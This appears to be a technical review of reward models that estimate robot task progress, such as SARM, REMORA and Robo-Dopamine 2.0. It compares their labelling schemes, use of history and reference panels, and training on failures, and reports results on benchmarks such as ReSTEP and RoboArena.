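A reward model can also use earlier frames to identify the stage of a task before it estimates progress. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *SARM* for long tasks such as folding a T-shirt. They point out that flattening a crumpled shirt may take a few movements or many, so labels based on elapsed time can give the same flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

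Annotators marked the beginning and end of each named stage in the demonstrations. The researchers then calculated the average share of the total time that each stage took. If ᾱₖ is this share for stage k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages, a frame that lies a fraction τ of the way through stage k has the label

y = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ τ

Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening it 40%, folding it 40% and putting it away 10%. A frame halfway through the folding then gets the label 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, even if the flattening took three times as long as usual. Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time, as in Robo-Dopamine.

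SARM has two networks, which both take a sequence of images and the robot's joint positions. The first assigns a probability to each stage, and the system picks the most probable one. The second receives this stage as an extra input and estimates τ.

Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 real attempts to fold a shirt, split evenly between successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier reward model that takes its labels from the frame index. SARM's squared error on held-out demonstrations was also about half of ReWiND's, 0.009 compared with 0.019.

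A reward model with named stages still needs history. In the repeated insertions, a developer could define the four rounds as four stages, but the block above the pegs would look the same in each. The first network could tell the rounds apart only if its input went back far enough to include evidence from earlier rounds. Otherwise it would have to guess, and a wrong guess would shift the progress estimate by at least a quarter of the task.

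When two stages are almost equally probable, a small change in the image can also change which stage is chosen. In the shirt example, flattening covers progress from 0.1 to 0.5 and folding covers 0.5 to 0.9. If the choice switches from flattening to folding while τ stays at 0.5, estimated progress jumps from 0.3 to 0.7.

The labels also assume a fixed order of stages, and Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that lacked the full sequence. If a robot could wipe a table and put away a cup in either order, this scheme would need a separate sequence for each order.

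### Carrying a memory from frame to frame

REMORA, a system from October 2026, stores its history in a small memory that it updates with each new frame. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, gave it eight memory slots per camera, each holding a vector of numbers. An update has three steps. The model first combines the old memory M_{t−1} with features of the new image to form a candidate memory C_t. It then mixes the two:

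M_t = LN((1 − G_t) ⊙ M_{t−1} + G_t ⊙ C_t)

G_t contains a weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and LN rescales the result. The closer a weight is to 1, the more of the old content it replaces. The model then adds information from the updated memory to the features of the current image and estimates progress from the result.

The memory stays the same size however long the rollout lasts, and the model processes only one new set of images at a time. A brief event can influence the memory even if evenly spaced sampling would have missed it, but the memory may not retain it. During training, errors at one frame are not propagated back through the memory to earlier frames, so the model gets no direct training signal for storing a detail that becomes important only a minute later.

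Wang and colleagues compared the recurrent memory with four frames taken from a fixed window, using a parcel-handling task. The mean absolute error in the progress estimates was 0.0149 when the window covered the last 0.1 seconds, 0.0120 for one second and 0.0114 for three seconds, compared with 0.0110 for the memory. Most of the benefit on this task came from the last few seconds. The parcel task has no identical rounds to count, so it tests memory less severely than the repeated insertions do.

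### Two plausible stages and their average

History may narrow the possible stages without leaving just one. Suppose the block is above the pegs and the memory suggests that this is the first or second round. Progress is then 0.125 or 0.375. If both are equally likely, a model that returns the average gives 0.25. That is the correct value for a different moment, when the first insertion is complete and the block sits on the pegs.

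REMORA avoids this by predicting a probability for each of 201 progress values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. Here the distribution would have one peak at 0.125 and another at 0.375. Where TimeRewarder reduces such a distribution to its mean, REMORA looks for the peaks that have enough support and picks the one nearest its previous estimate:

ŷ_t = the supported peak z that minimises |z − ŷ_{t−1}|

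If the previous estimate was 0.36, the new one is 0.375. The estimate can still fall when the robot makes a mistake, because the peak at the old value should then disappear.

The median, a common alternative to the mean, also has a problem when the distribution has two peaks, because a small change in probability can move it from one peak to the other. For example, it lies in the lower peak when that peak has 51% of the probability, but jumps to the upper peak when that share falls to 49%.

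The nearest-peak rule relies on the previous estimate being right. If the model picks the wrong peak, the rule keeps it there for as long as that peak remains plausible. The rule also fails when two peaks are equally near, as sometimes happens. For example, progress is 0.25 after the first insertion. When the arm lifts the block off the pegs for the next round, the possible values are 0.125 and 0.375. Both are the same distance from 0.25, so the model can only tell which is correct by using the memory.

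### REMORA and SARM on the same recordings

To train and test REMORA, Wang and colleagues collected ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot recordings totalling about 15.7 hours. In 1,953 recordings, the robot centres a parcel, turns it over so that the label faces up and pushes it away, skipping either of the first two steps if it is unnecessary. In the other 1,203, it takes a medicine bottle from a bin, turns the bottle's code towards a camera and places the bottle in a basket. Annotators marked the stages and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

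The progress labels rise steadily within each stage and fall during marked mistakes, but no faster than they rose just before the mistake. For example, if progress has reached 0.40 at a rate of 0.002 per frame, a mistake lasting 50 frames lowers it to 0.30. The label then climbs again to reach its planned value at the end of the stage. This rule is rough, since a falling bottle can undo a whole grasp in a fraction of a second.

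The researchers trained SARM on the same labels. In the table, the rank correlation compares predictions with these labels instead of with time, so correctly predicting a fall can raise a model's score. The curvature error measures how much sudden changes in slope differ between the predictions and the labels.

| Test result | Parcels: REMORA | Parcels: SARM | Bottles: REMORA | Bottles: SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
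| Mean absolute error | 0.0110 | 0.0177 | 0.0331 | 0.0347 |
| Rank correlation with labels | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.978 |
| Curvature error | 0.0042 | 0.0129 | 0.0057 | 0.0166 |

REMORA's error is 38% lower than SARM's on the parcels, but only one of the 196 parcel test recordings contains a mistake. On the bottles, where 25 of the 120 recordings contain mistakes, REMORA's error is 5% lower, and SARM orders the moments of a recording more accurately. REMORA's predictions are much smoother on both tasks. These results are better evidence that REMORA tracks ordinary progress than that it detects mistakes. Even in the bottle recordings, marked mistakes take up only about 3% of the frames with stage labels, so they have little effect on an average over all frames.

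When Wang and colleagues replaced the nearest-peak rule with the median of the same predicted distribution, the error on the bottles rose from 0.0331 to 0.0604, well above SARM's. On the parcels, the median was slightly better (0.0109 compared with 0.0110). This fits the idea that the rule helps when mistakes make the stage uncertain, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. The researchers did not train a policy with REMORA, so its value as a reward remains untested.

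### Reading the clock instead of the task

A model with access to history can often estimate how long the robot has been working. In demonstrations, elapsed time is nearly enough to predict the label, so the model may learn to rely on it and ignore what the robot achieves.

The pattern is common among existing reward models. Liang and colleagues tested reward models on real executions in which the robot lost progress or never finished the task. For nearly two thirds of the models, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these executions. Some of the models score pairs and don't take a long history as input, so time-based labels are probably also a cause.

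One countermeasure is to hide the positions of later frames. A transformer, the type of network in most of these models, normally receives a code for each frame's position, and from these codes it could learn that the eighth frame tends to have a high label. ReWiND gives a position code only to the first frame, so the model still has a marked starting point for comparison. Chen and colleagues adopted this in SARM.

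Shuffling all frames but the first, as GVL does, goes further, because position then no longer gives away the answer.

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines shuffling with irregular sampling. Its model predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. If the model received eight evenly spaced frames from a 35-second video, the correct answers would be 35, 30, 25 and so on down to 0. After working out the first two, it could find the others by subtraction, even if the robot had failed halfway. RynnValue therefore trains on frames from random moments, such as 0, 2, 11, 13, 20, 29, 30 and 35 seconds, so that the gaps between answers vary.

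The model could still estimate the time left for one frame by copying from its estimate for another. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues restrict attention, the mechanism through which parts of a transformer's input exchange information. The part of the network that estimates one frame's value can use the images and the instruction, but not the parts that estimate other frames' values.

In Liang and colleagues' benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter version of RynnValue detected 51% of the moments when the robot lost progress, but only 15% of the losses it flagged were real. The model's scores don't simply rise with time, but the result doesn't show how much each countermeasure contributes.

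Shuffling also removes information that the model needs for tasks with repeated rounds. If eight frames show the block alternately above and on the pegs, their order distinguishes the first round from the fourth. Irregular sampling preserves this information as long as the frames stay in time order and include every round. The best countermeasure therefore depends on whether the model has to count rounds or only needs earlier views of the scene, in which case shuffling does little harm.

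The panels in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* keep the frames in order but don't give their times. Very early in a rollout, the number of padded cells shows how many observations there have been. Once the panel is full, a slow rollout and a fast one with the same events produce nearly the same nine images. The insertion results suggest that the model used more than elapsed time. A reward that tracked only time would be about the same whatever the arm did, so it should not have raised the number of insertions from 46 to 67.

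A developer can check for the problem by repeating one frame of a recorded rollout many times, as if the robot had stopped. The estimate should stay level during the pause. If it keeps rising, the model is using time or the length of the history as a substitute for progress.

Longer input can also make a model miss short setbacks, even when the model doesn't rely on elapsed time. When Liang and colleagues gave seven general-purpose models a whole sequence instead of a pair, all seven missed more losses of progress, though fewer of the losses they reported were false.

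### Training on clean histories, working with messy ones

In ReSTEP's bottle recordings, mistakes are much more common when a policy controls the robot. They occur in 66 of the 959 expert demonstrations (7%), compared with 179 of the 244 recordings (73%) where a policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in when necessary. A reward model trained only on expert histories will therefore often receive a history unlike any in its training data.

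Giving the model the history can cause errors even when the current image is familiar. In expert recordings of the repeated insertions, the block approaches the pegs once for every successful insertion, so a model can learn to predict every label correctly by counting approaches. During a rollout, the arm may miss twice before it succeeds. The history then contains three approaches but one insertion, and the model may predict that the task is three quarters complete when it is only one quarter complete.

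Tests on demonstrations don't reveal such errors, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. SARM normally trains partly on *rewound* sequences, in which the last part of a demonstration runs backwards to imitate a loss of progress. Trained without them, it had a squared error of 0.008 on held-out shirt-folding demonstrations, about the same as the usual 0.009, but it correctly classified only 30 of the 36 real attempts, down from 35. All the additional errors were on attempts that failed or only partly succeeded. On a task of unloading dishes from a rack, removing the rewound sequences didn't change the error on demonstrations, but it reduced correct classifications from 30 to 27 out of 36.

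Rewinding a recording gives the model examples of falling progress, but it doesn't produce realistic mistakes. A can that slips from a gripper doesn't retrace the path along which the arm lifted it. A rewound recording also doesn't show what robots commonly do after a mistake, such as searching for the object, trying a new grasp or carrying on with an empty gripper.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* has a similar gap. Its ordinary training pairs come with panels from the same expert demonstration. The edited images of failures come with panels from the successful original, so the model learns to recognise a failure in the current pair but is never trained on a history that contains one. The researchers also did not train the model on rollouts from the policies it later rewarded. The gain in the insertion experiment shows that a model trained on expert histories can still be useful on real rollouts, at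 least when the policy has already learned from 40 demonstrations. Rollouts from a less trained policy would differ more from the expert histories.

REMORA's training data include real mistakes and the recoveries that follow. But every recording in ReSTEP ends in success, and after each mistake the labels climb back towards the end of the stage. The model has therefore never been trained on a rollout in which the robot drops the bottle and doesn't pick it up again.

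## Showing the model a successful execution for reference

Rollout history shows a reward model what has happened so far, but not what should have happened. An empty gripper moving towards the box is easier to recognise as a failure beside a picture of the same moment with a can in the gripper. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* provides such pictures during training in a *reference panel*, whose frames all come from a successful execution.

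### How a reference panel works

Reference panels accompany training pairs that contain edited images. Suppose a successful recording of 101 frames shows a robot putting a can in a box, and an image-editing model has removed the can from the gripper in every frame from 30 onwards. The training software then builds an example from frames 20 and 60 in four steps:

1. It takes frame 20 as the "before" observation. The edit starts later, so this image is unchanged.
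2. It takes the edited version of frame 60, with the empty gripper, as the "after" observation.
3. It fills the first panel with nine frames between 0 and 19, and the second with nine frames between 21 and 59. All of them come from the original recording, so the later ones show the can in the gripper.
4. It adds images of the start and the goal, also from the original recording.

The correct hop for this pair is negative. If the editor had instead placed a board in front of part of the scene, the panels would be the same, but the correct hop would be +0.50, as for the unedited pair. The panels therefore don't determine the hop's sign. The model has to infer the sign from the queried images and learn which differences from the reference matter, since the board and the can's absence can both make frame 60 look different from the frames in the panels.

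The panel contains no edited frames, so it still shows how the task should proceed, and the evidence of failure stays in the pair that the model scores. Leaving out edited frames probably also has a practical benefit, because the editor handles each frame and each camera separately. Nine edited frames could be inconsistent, with an object changing shape between them, and the model might then learn to detect editing errors instead of failed grasps.

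### Why the robot uses its own history instead

An edited frame has an exact counterpart in the recording it came from, but a frame from a new rollout does not. At step 60 the robot may still be reaching for a can that it had already grasped by then in the recording, and the can may be somewhere else. The panels therefore contain rollout history when the robot is working, although *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* also allows reference frames if an aligned expert recording is available.

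Alignment can affect how often a policy that follows a reference trajectory succeeds. In *Robotic Spatiotemporal Editing* (2026), such a policy picked up a cube in 67 of 100 simulated trials when the step count determined its place in the reference, and in 83 when a learned progress estimate did. A reward model can't use this method directly, because it would need a good progress estimate to choose the frames from which it estimates progress.

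Replacing the reference frames with history also removes a useful contrast. In training, an image edited to show an empty gripper appears beside frames of a full one. After a real empty grasp, the panel gradually fills with frames of the same empty gripper, so a model that had learned to detect a mismatch between the panel and the current image would have none to detect.

### What the panels add offline

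The researchers measured value-order correlation on five groups of test videos: ordinary successes, tasks that require temporal memory, failures, harmless variations, and temporal tasks with edits, such as the gripper not releasing an object. Ordinary videos came with panels from the same recording, and edited videos came with reference panels.

With panels, the mean score over the five groups rose from 0.967 to 0.986. About half of that rise came from harmless variations, which the benchmark calls OOD-robust, where the score rose from 0.906 to 0.958.

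VOC is a rank correlation here, and its formula gives a sense of scale. If d is the number of places by which a frame is out of order in a video of n frames, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

so the root-mean-square displacement is roughly n√[(1 − ρ)/6]. If every video had the average score, a typical frame in a 100-frame video with a harmless variation would be about 13 places out of order without panels and 8 with them. For the overall mean, the displacement falls from about 7 places to 5.

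The researchers also varied the grid size and the number of panels between the two observations. The table gives mean VOC for the new model.

| Grid | No panel between | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| 2×2 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| 3×3 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| 4×4 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.976 |

A 3×3 grid with one or two panels between the observations worked best, and the older reward model showed the same pattern when the researchers trained it with panels. The 4×4 grid did worse, which is consistent with the fixed budget for image data. Most of the benefit came from the frames before the two observations. With no panel between the observations, increasing the number of earlier frames from one to nine raised the score from 0.966 to 0.991. Adding a panel between the observations then raised it by only 0.002.

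The layout with the best score in the sweep, 0.993, scores 0.986 in the main results. This difference is larger than many of the gaps in the table, and the reason for it is unclear. The researchers trained each configuration once, so the sweep supports using nine frames rather than one, but it is not enough to choose between one panel and two.

Panels that the researchers prepared in advance also gave better scores than panels that the software assembled while loading the data. Assembling them during loading changed the image order and prompt wording, so the model may be sensitive to the format of its input. This matters in practice because a robot's panels have to be assembled as it works.

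The order of the training examples had a much smaller effect. Training first on pairs with large hops and then mainly on small ones, with a quarter of the second stage reserved for large hops, gave a mean VOC of 0.9872. The same pairs in random order gave 0.9858.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The same trained model produced both figures, 0.967 without panels and 0.986 with them. The researchers present this comparison as isolating the benefit of context, but the model was trained with panels. Removing them gives it an unfamiliar input, which could lower the 0.967 figure. A model trained without panels would be a fairer baseline.

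| Starting model | Panels in training | VOC without panels | VOC with panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model | No | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| Older reward model | No | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| Older reward model | Yes | 0.958 | 0.988 |

All four models trained on edited images and the same general questions about pictures. When each model is tested with the input format it trained on, the mean rises from 0.967 without panels to 0.986 with them for the first starting model, and from 0.967 to 0.988 for the second. A weak baseline therefore doesn't fully explain the gain. Roughly half of the gain appears even when a model that never trained with panels receives them at test time.

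The gain on harmless variations is less certain. With panels, the new model scored 0.958 on this group, which is 0.052 above its score without them (0.906) but only 0.019 above the older reward model's 0.939. The older model used no panels and wasn't trained on edited images. The new model may have learned to rely on the clean panel when something covers the scene, which would make it perform worse without one. The published averages for models trained without panels aren't broken down by group, so they can't confirm this.

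### Whether the panel reveals the answer

A reference panel may also raise VOC without helping the model interpret the queried images. The panel ends just before the queried moment, so its last frame shows the original scene at almost the same point in the task. If a board hides the gripper in frame 60, an unobstructed view of frame 59 may be enough to estimate progress. Early in an episode, the number of padded cells also indicates progress, because it falls as the episode advances.

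This knowledge can raise a model's VOC score. On harmless variations, correct progress rises with the frame index, so a model that recovers the index from the panel can order the frames while ignoring the edited images. The clock-only control showed the same weakness, since elapsed time alone gave a perfect score. On failures, the model still needs the queried image to detect that something is wrong, but the panel can reveal how far into the recording the failure lies, which is what the failure labels encode.

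This explanation is an inference from how the panels are built, and the published tests neither confirm it nor rule it out. In one simulated episode at a sink in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, an object blocks part of the view. The older model's estimate stayed near zero until late in the episode, while the new model with panels followed the correct order closely through the early and middle parts. This result would be expected whether the panel helped the model understand the blocked view or the model simply read its progress from the panel.

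Two controls would separate these possibilities. The first keeps the queried frames the same but takes the reference frames from an earlier or later part of the recording. If the estimate shifts with the reference frames, the model is inferring progress from them. The second is a model that receives the usual panels but a blank image in place of each queried observation. If it still scored close to 0.958 on harmless variations, the test would be weak evidence of how well the full model handles them.

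Applying the same variation to the panel would also help. A changed background or an added distractor lasts for the whole edited episode, and on a real robot it would also appear in the rollout history. The offline test instead provides a clean view of the scene, which the robot would not have had.

None of this accounts for the improvement in the repeated insertions, because the robot received rollout history but no reference frames in those trials. The offline and real-robot gains therefore support different claims, and the offline results can't replace the real-robot results as evidence.

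### Comparing with a goal image

Other reward models do use a successful execution for reference while the robot works. Their behaviour is easiest to compare when the robot does the task in a valid way that the reference doesn't show. For example, the reference might show a red can being put in the box before a blue one, while the robot starts with the blue can.

A single goal image, as in VIP, does not restrict the order. However, Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that visual references are sensitive to changes in viewpoint, object appearance, layout and the robot's body. A different but equally acceptable final arrangement of the cans could get a low score.

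A reward based on distance to a goal image can also penalise a useful detour. If a robot puts down a badly gripped can to grasp it again, the scene briefly looks less like the goal. Liang and colleagues point out that a distance-based score can treat this as lost progress.

GVL needs no demonstration and relies on a general model's knowledge of the task. The order of the cans may then cause less trouble, but if the model's knowledge of how the task should go is wrong, there is no example to correct it.

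### Locating one image in a demonstration

A full demonstration contains more information than a goal image. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to place a single observation within a demonstration. The demonstration is either a set of key frames with progress values or a list of written steps. The model first finds the closest step, then determines whether the observation comes before, near or after it, and finally estimates progress as a percentage. For an observation a quarter of the way from a step at 40% to one at 60%, the correct answer is 45%.

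The model first learned from 25,000 examples with written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning on another 20,000. Most of the reward was for finding the right step, and a smaller part was for the accuracy of the percentage.

On a benchmark of 3,325 observations from 240 robot recordings, the model's normalised error with image demonstrations was 13.8, compared with 18.9 for GPT-5 and 32.2 for its base model. Prompting alone was less reliable. Asking models to follow the same two steps lowered GPT-5's error by only 0.6 and made a 7-billion-parameter model much worse.

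The benchmark also contains observations that don't fit the demonstration, for which the correct response is "N/A". Most general models gave a percentage anyway. ProgressLM gave "N/A" for these much more consistently, but it also wrongly rejected 0.1% of answerable observations when the camera angle matched the demonstration and 11.7% when it differed. The robot could therefore be left without a score if the camera moves between the demonstration and the rollout.

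These tests don't show how the model handles a different valid way of doing the task, because each answerable observation comes from the same execution as its demonstration. If the demonstration puts the red can in the box first, an observation with the blue can in the box and the red one still on the table matches no key frame. To give a percentage, the model would have to ignore the demonstration's order, while "N/A" would be accurate but useless as a reward. A demonstration also doesn't help when a task repeats identical rounds, because a single image could come from any of them.

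### Following a demonstration at the robot's own pace

Comparing short clips instead of single images captures the direction of movement. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare five-frame clips. The model learned from ordinary videos, without robot data or progress labels. Clips from the same stretch of video counted as similar, while clips from elsewhere or played in reverse counted as different.

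In use, the system divides one demonstration into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value by its position in time. It compares the robot's latest clip with all of them and finds the best match. The progress estimate changes only if the match is strong enough and lies further along than any earlier one:

p_t = π_j if g(c_t, r_j) ≥ δ_j and π_j > p_{t−1}; otherwise p_t = p_{t−1}

Here c_t is the robot's clip, r_j is the best-matching reference clip, π_j is its progress value, g is the similarity score, and δ_j is the minimum score required. The robot can pause or work more slowly than the demonstrator because the method doesn't match the two recordings by step count.

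After 90 practice rollouts on a real robot, a policy trained with RARM's reward folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 trials. A policy trained with only a success reward succeeded in 7, and one trained with Robometer's reward in 9. On simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues also tested the policies by pushing the arm away from its path. RARM's success rate fell from 95.6% without a push to 78.9% after a 10 cm push and 48.2% after a 20 cm push. Robometer's fell from 48.8% without a push to 23.7% after a 20 cm push. Both kept about half of their original success rate at 20 cm, so most of RARM's advantage there comes from its higher success rate without a push.

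If the robot starts with the blue can, its clips may not match any part of the demonstration well enough. The estimate then stays the same, and the robot earns no points until the scene resembles the demonstration again. The robot is not penalised, but the reward still favours the demonstrated route. The robot earns one point each time the estimate reaches a new maximum, regardless of the size of the increase, so a rollout that follows the demonstration step by step can collect many more points than one that reaches the same result in a different order. Yang and colleagues leave the coverage of distinct strategies for future work.

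They also list repeated stages as a limitation. In the insertion task, the end of the first insertion may match the end of the demonstration. The estimate would then jump close to 1, and the remaining three insertions would earn almost no reward.

### Choosing or combining references

A better-matched demonstration can avoid some of these problems. *RoboDemo* (2026) selects one from a library by comparing the instruction and the opening scene, using a scorer trained on a GPT model's rankings of candidates. The library might include a demonstration that starts with the blue can, but the opening scene looks the same whichever can the robot is about to pick up, so the system can't reliably select a demonstration with the matching order at the start.

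*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) joins several demonstrations into a graph instead. Each moment is a node, and links connect moments from different recordings if the camera views and the robot's joint positions are similar. Progress depends on the shortest path to the goal, so a detour in one demonstration need not count as progress if another recording shows a quicker way. This allows more than one route, provided the demonstrations cover each one. If a task repeats identical rounds, however, the graph could link the first round to the last, which would make the task appear almost finished at the start.

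The reference can also be a prediction. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next, given the instruction and recent images, and compares the prediction with what the robot does. This method needs no demonstration during the rollout. A valid movement may score badly if the model predicted a different one, such as a reach for the red can.

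### Using the policy's own successes

The policy itself can supply references as it learns. In Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, the training system collects a batch of rollouts and converts each complete video into a vector, using a network pretrained to model how scenes change. It groups the vectors of the successful rollouts into clusters and measures how far each failed rollout lies from the nearest cluster centre. Successes get a reward of 1, and failures get

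g_i = φ((d_i − d̄) / σ_d)

where d_i is the squared distance for rollout i, d̄ and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation over all failures, and φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for shorter distances.

Because of the scaling, the reward measures how a failed rollout compares with other failures, not its absolute progress. Suppose three failed rollouts have distances of 2, 4 and 6, and φ is the logistic sigmoid. Their rewards are about 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. If all three distances were ten times as large, the rewards would be the same. The method also gives each rollout a single score, so it doesn't identify when something went wrong.

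Fei and colleagues started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, its success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 reinforcement learning steps. On the longest tasks, it rose from 17.3% to 98.6%.

This approach handles different routes better than a fixed demonstration does, at least after the policy has completed them. A rollout that succeeds by placing the blue can first gets the full reward regardless of how other rollouts succeeded, and can serve as a reference for later failures in the same batch. But if every successful rollout placed the red can first, a rollout that places the blue can and then drops the red one may still score poorly.

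The system needs at least one successful execution to compare with and a separate signal that identifies successes. A policy that succeeds in one of 120 rollouts would produce no success in almost six out of ten batches of 64 rollouts. Those batches would have no reference, even though a progress score would be most useful at this stage of training.

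## Teaching the model failures and harmless variations

A reward model trained mostly on successful demonstrations learns little about what failure looks like. It may give a low score to a good execution because the tablecloth was not in the training data, or a high score to a robot that neatly puts the wrong object in the box. Failures are scarce in the data because researchers record most demonstrations to train policies by imitation, so they keep the expert ones and filter out the failures.

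Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, measured the effect on real robots. Their rollouts came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several sites run competing policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers checked how often a reward model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator. ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing. On tasks that require a tool, such as erasing a whiteboard, they ranked 52% to 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

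These figures depend partly on how the researchers scored a whole rollout. They added up the model's scores for all its steps, so a long failure could get a higher total than a quick success. One example from their own robot doesn't have this problem. The robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

### Harmless variations and task-invalid states

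A *harmless variation*, such as a new tablecloth, changes how the scene looks but not how far the task has progressed. In a *task-invalid state*, such as an empty grasp, the task has gone wrong. Both may be unfamiliar to the model, but a harmless variation should not change the score, while a task-invalid state should lower it.

A measure of how unfamiliar an image is can't separate failures from harmless variations, because a new tablecloth changes much of the picture, while a missing can changes only a small patch between the gripper's fingers. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the instruction. A blue can is as good as a red one if the robot has to "put the can in the box", but it is the wrong object if the robot has to "put the red can in the box".

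Tian and colleagues argue that a model trained only on positive examples is extremely hard to calibrate against false positives, because its training data contains no failures. This is their reply to researchers who would rather have the model estimate its own uncertainty than collect failures. Such a model could still give no score when its uncertainty is high, but then good executions on an unfamiliar tablecloth would also get no score.

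### Where negative examples come from

Researchers get negative examples from several sources, which cover different mistakes. The table illustrates each source with the example of a robot that should put a can in a box.

| Source | What the example shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed video | The can rises out of the box and returns to the table | Slips, missed grasps and collisions |
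| Clipped video | The recording stops with the can in mid-air | Anything going wrong |
| Changed instruction | The same video, with the instruction "put the cup in the box" | Clumsy work on the right task |
| Simulation | The gripper closes beside the can | The look and physics of the real scene |
| Edited images | The can vanishes from the gripper | What the arm does after a mistake |
| Recorded failures | The can slips and rolls away | Progress labels, and most rare or dangerous events |

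Reversed video is the easiest of these failure examples to produce. ReWiND and SARM train on it. Liang and colleagues also use it for Robometer, which they train to prefer a segment of a demonstration to the same segment played backwards, or forwards and then partly back.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, keep the video running forwards and change its ending or its instruction. Their software cuts off successful recordings at fixed early, middle and late points. Separately, a vision-language model describes a recording, and a language model proposes other instructions that the robot's actions in it would fulfil only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. Scores run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and a final automatic check rejects examples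 whose score doesn't fit the rubric.

Robometer labels mismatches more bluntly, giving every frame a progress of 0 when a video is paired with another recording's instruction. This would be a problem in the pepper example, because until the arm turns towards the pot, the video looks just like the start of a good attempt to reach the shelf, where the same frames would have rising labels. Such conflicts should be rare, since instructions drawn at random from a million recordings will seldom be this similar.

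Lee and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter version of their model to test what their additions contribute. The numbers below are average errors, in points on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

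They conclude that RoboArena's real failures are too narrow on their own, since they all come from one robot platform. The table supports this, but the size of the benefit depends on the test. Outside RoboArena, the benchmark contains examples made with the same two methods, which gives an advantage to a model trained on such examples. Without such examples in training, every video from outside RoboArena has the top score of 5, so the model can learn to give a 5 to anything that doesn't look like RoboArena's robot. On RoboArena's rollouts, where the failures are real, the added examples made no visible difference. But all three models had trained on other RoboArena rollouts, so the result doesn't show how much the added examples would help a laboratory with no real failures.

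When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to train a real robot, the model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, even though training with changed instructions should teach a model not to do this. These scores ended episodes too early and reinforced the mistake.

### Failures in simulation

Reused demonstrations show only competent movements. A simulator can add the missing physical events and label them without human help, because it tracks the position of every object. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides picking and placing into five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and disturbs the robot during one or more of them.

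| Episode type | How the simulator causes it | Progress label | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No disturbance | Rises throughout | 2,303 |
| Collision | The planner ignores obstacles | Rises until the collision, then falls | 2,511 |
| Miss | The grasp target is off to one side | Rises until the failed grasp, then falls | 2,603 |
| Fall | Random rotations while the arm carries the object | Rises until the drop, then falls | 2,295 |
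| Jitter | Small random joint movements at every step | Lower than for a smooth execution | 2,514 |
| Recovery | A collision, then a new plan | Falls at the collision, then rises again | 255 |

A disturbance doesn't always cause the intended failure. A gripper that aims slightly to one side may still catch the object. The software therefore checks each episode against the simulator's state and discards those that don't show the intended failure. In an episode meant to show a miss, the object must end up almost exactly where it started, and in one meant to show a fall, the robot must first have held the object well above the table.

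What happens in each episode is clearer than how it should be labeled. After a drop, the label keeps falling even though the object is no longer moving, so it reflects the time since the mistake as well as the state of the task. A shaky but successful execution gets a lower score than a smooth one, so the label also mixes movement quality with progress. Recoveries make up only 2% of the simulated episodes, although a learning policy should benefit greatly from them.

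Fang and colleagues combined these episodes with others from two more simulators and from DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings, for a total of about 27,000. On test episodes from the same sources, the model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without any failures. That version also lacked the failures from the other sources, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of the simulated collisions and drops. Judging real scenes evidently remained difficult despite the simulated failures, since the full model's error was 0.081 on the Isaac Sim episodes but 0.259 on DROID. The other models tested had errors of 0.48 or more on DROID, though none of them had trained on these labels.

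### Learning from recorded failures

Recorded failures include events that nobody thought to simulate, but they rarely come with progress labels. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by training Robometer to compare recordings. The model receives a successful recording and a failed one with the same instruction, and outputs a probability P that the first is better. The loss is

−log P  if the first recording is better

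−log(1 − P)  if the second is better

The loss is 0.22 if the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gives 0.2. Each recording contributes eight frames, so the model can't use video length to guess which one succeeded. This training doesn't show when the failure happened. Unlabelled failures affect the model's progress output only indirectly, through the network it shares with the comparison output.

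The dataset, RBM-1M, contains about 1.06 million trajectories. About 140,000 come from collections that include failed or suboptimal attempts, and nearly three quarters of those trajectories came from simulators. The dataset therefore has few recordings of real robots failing, even though it was built to include them.

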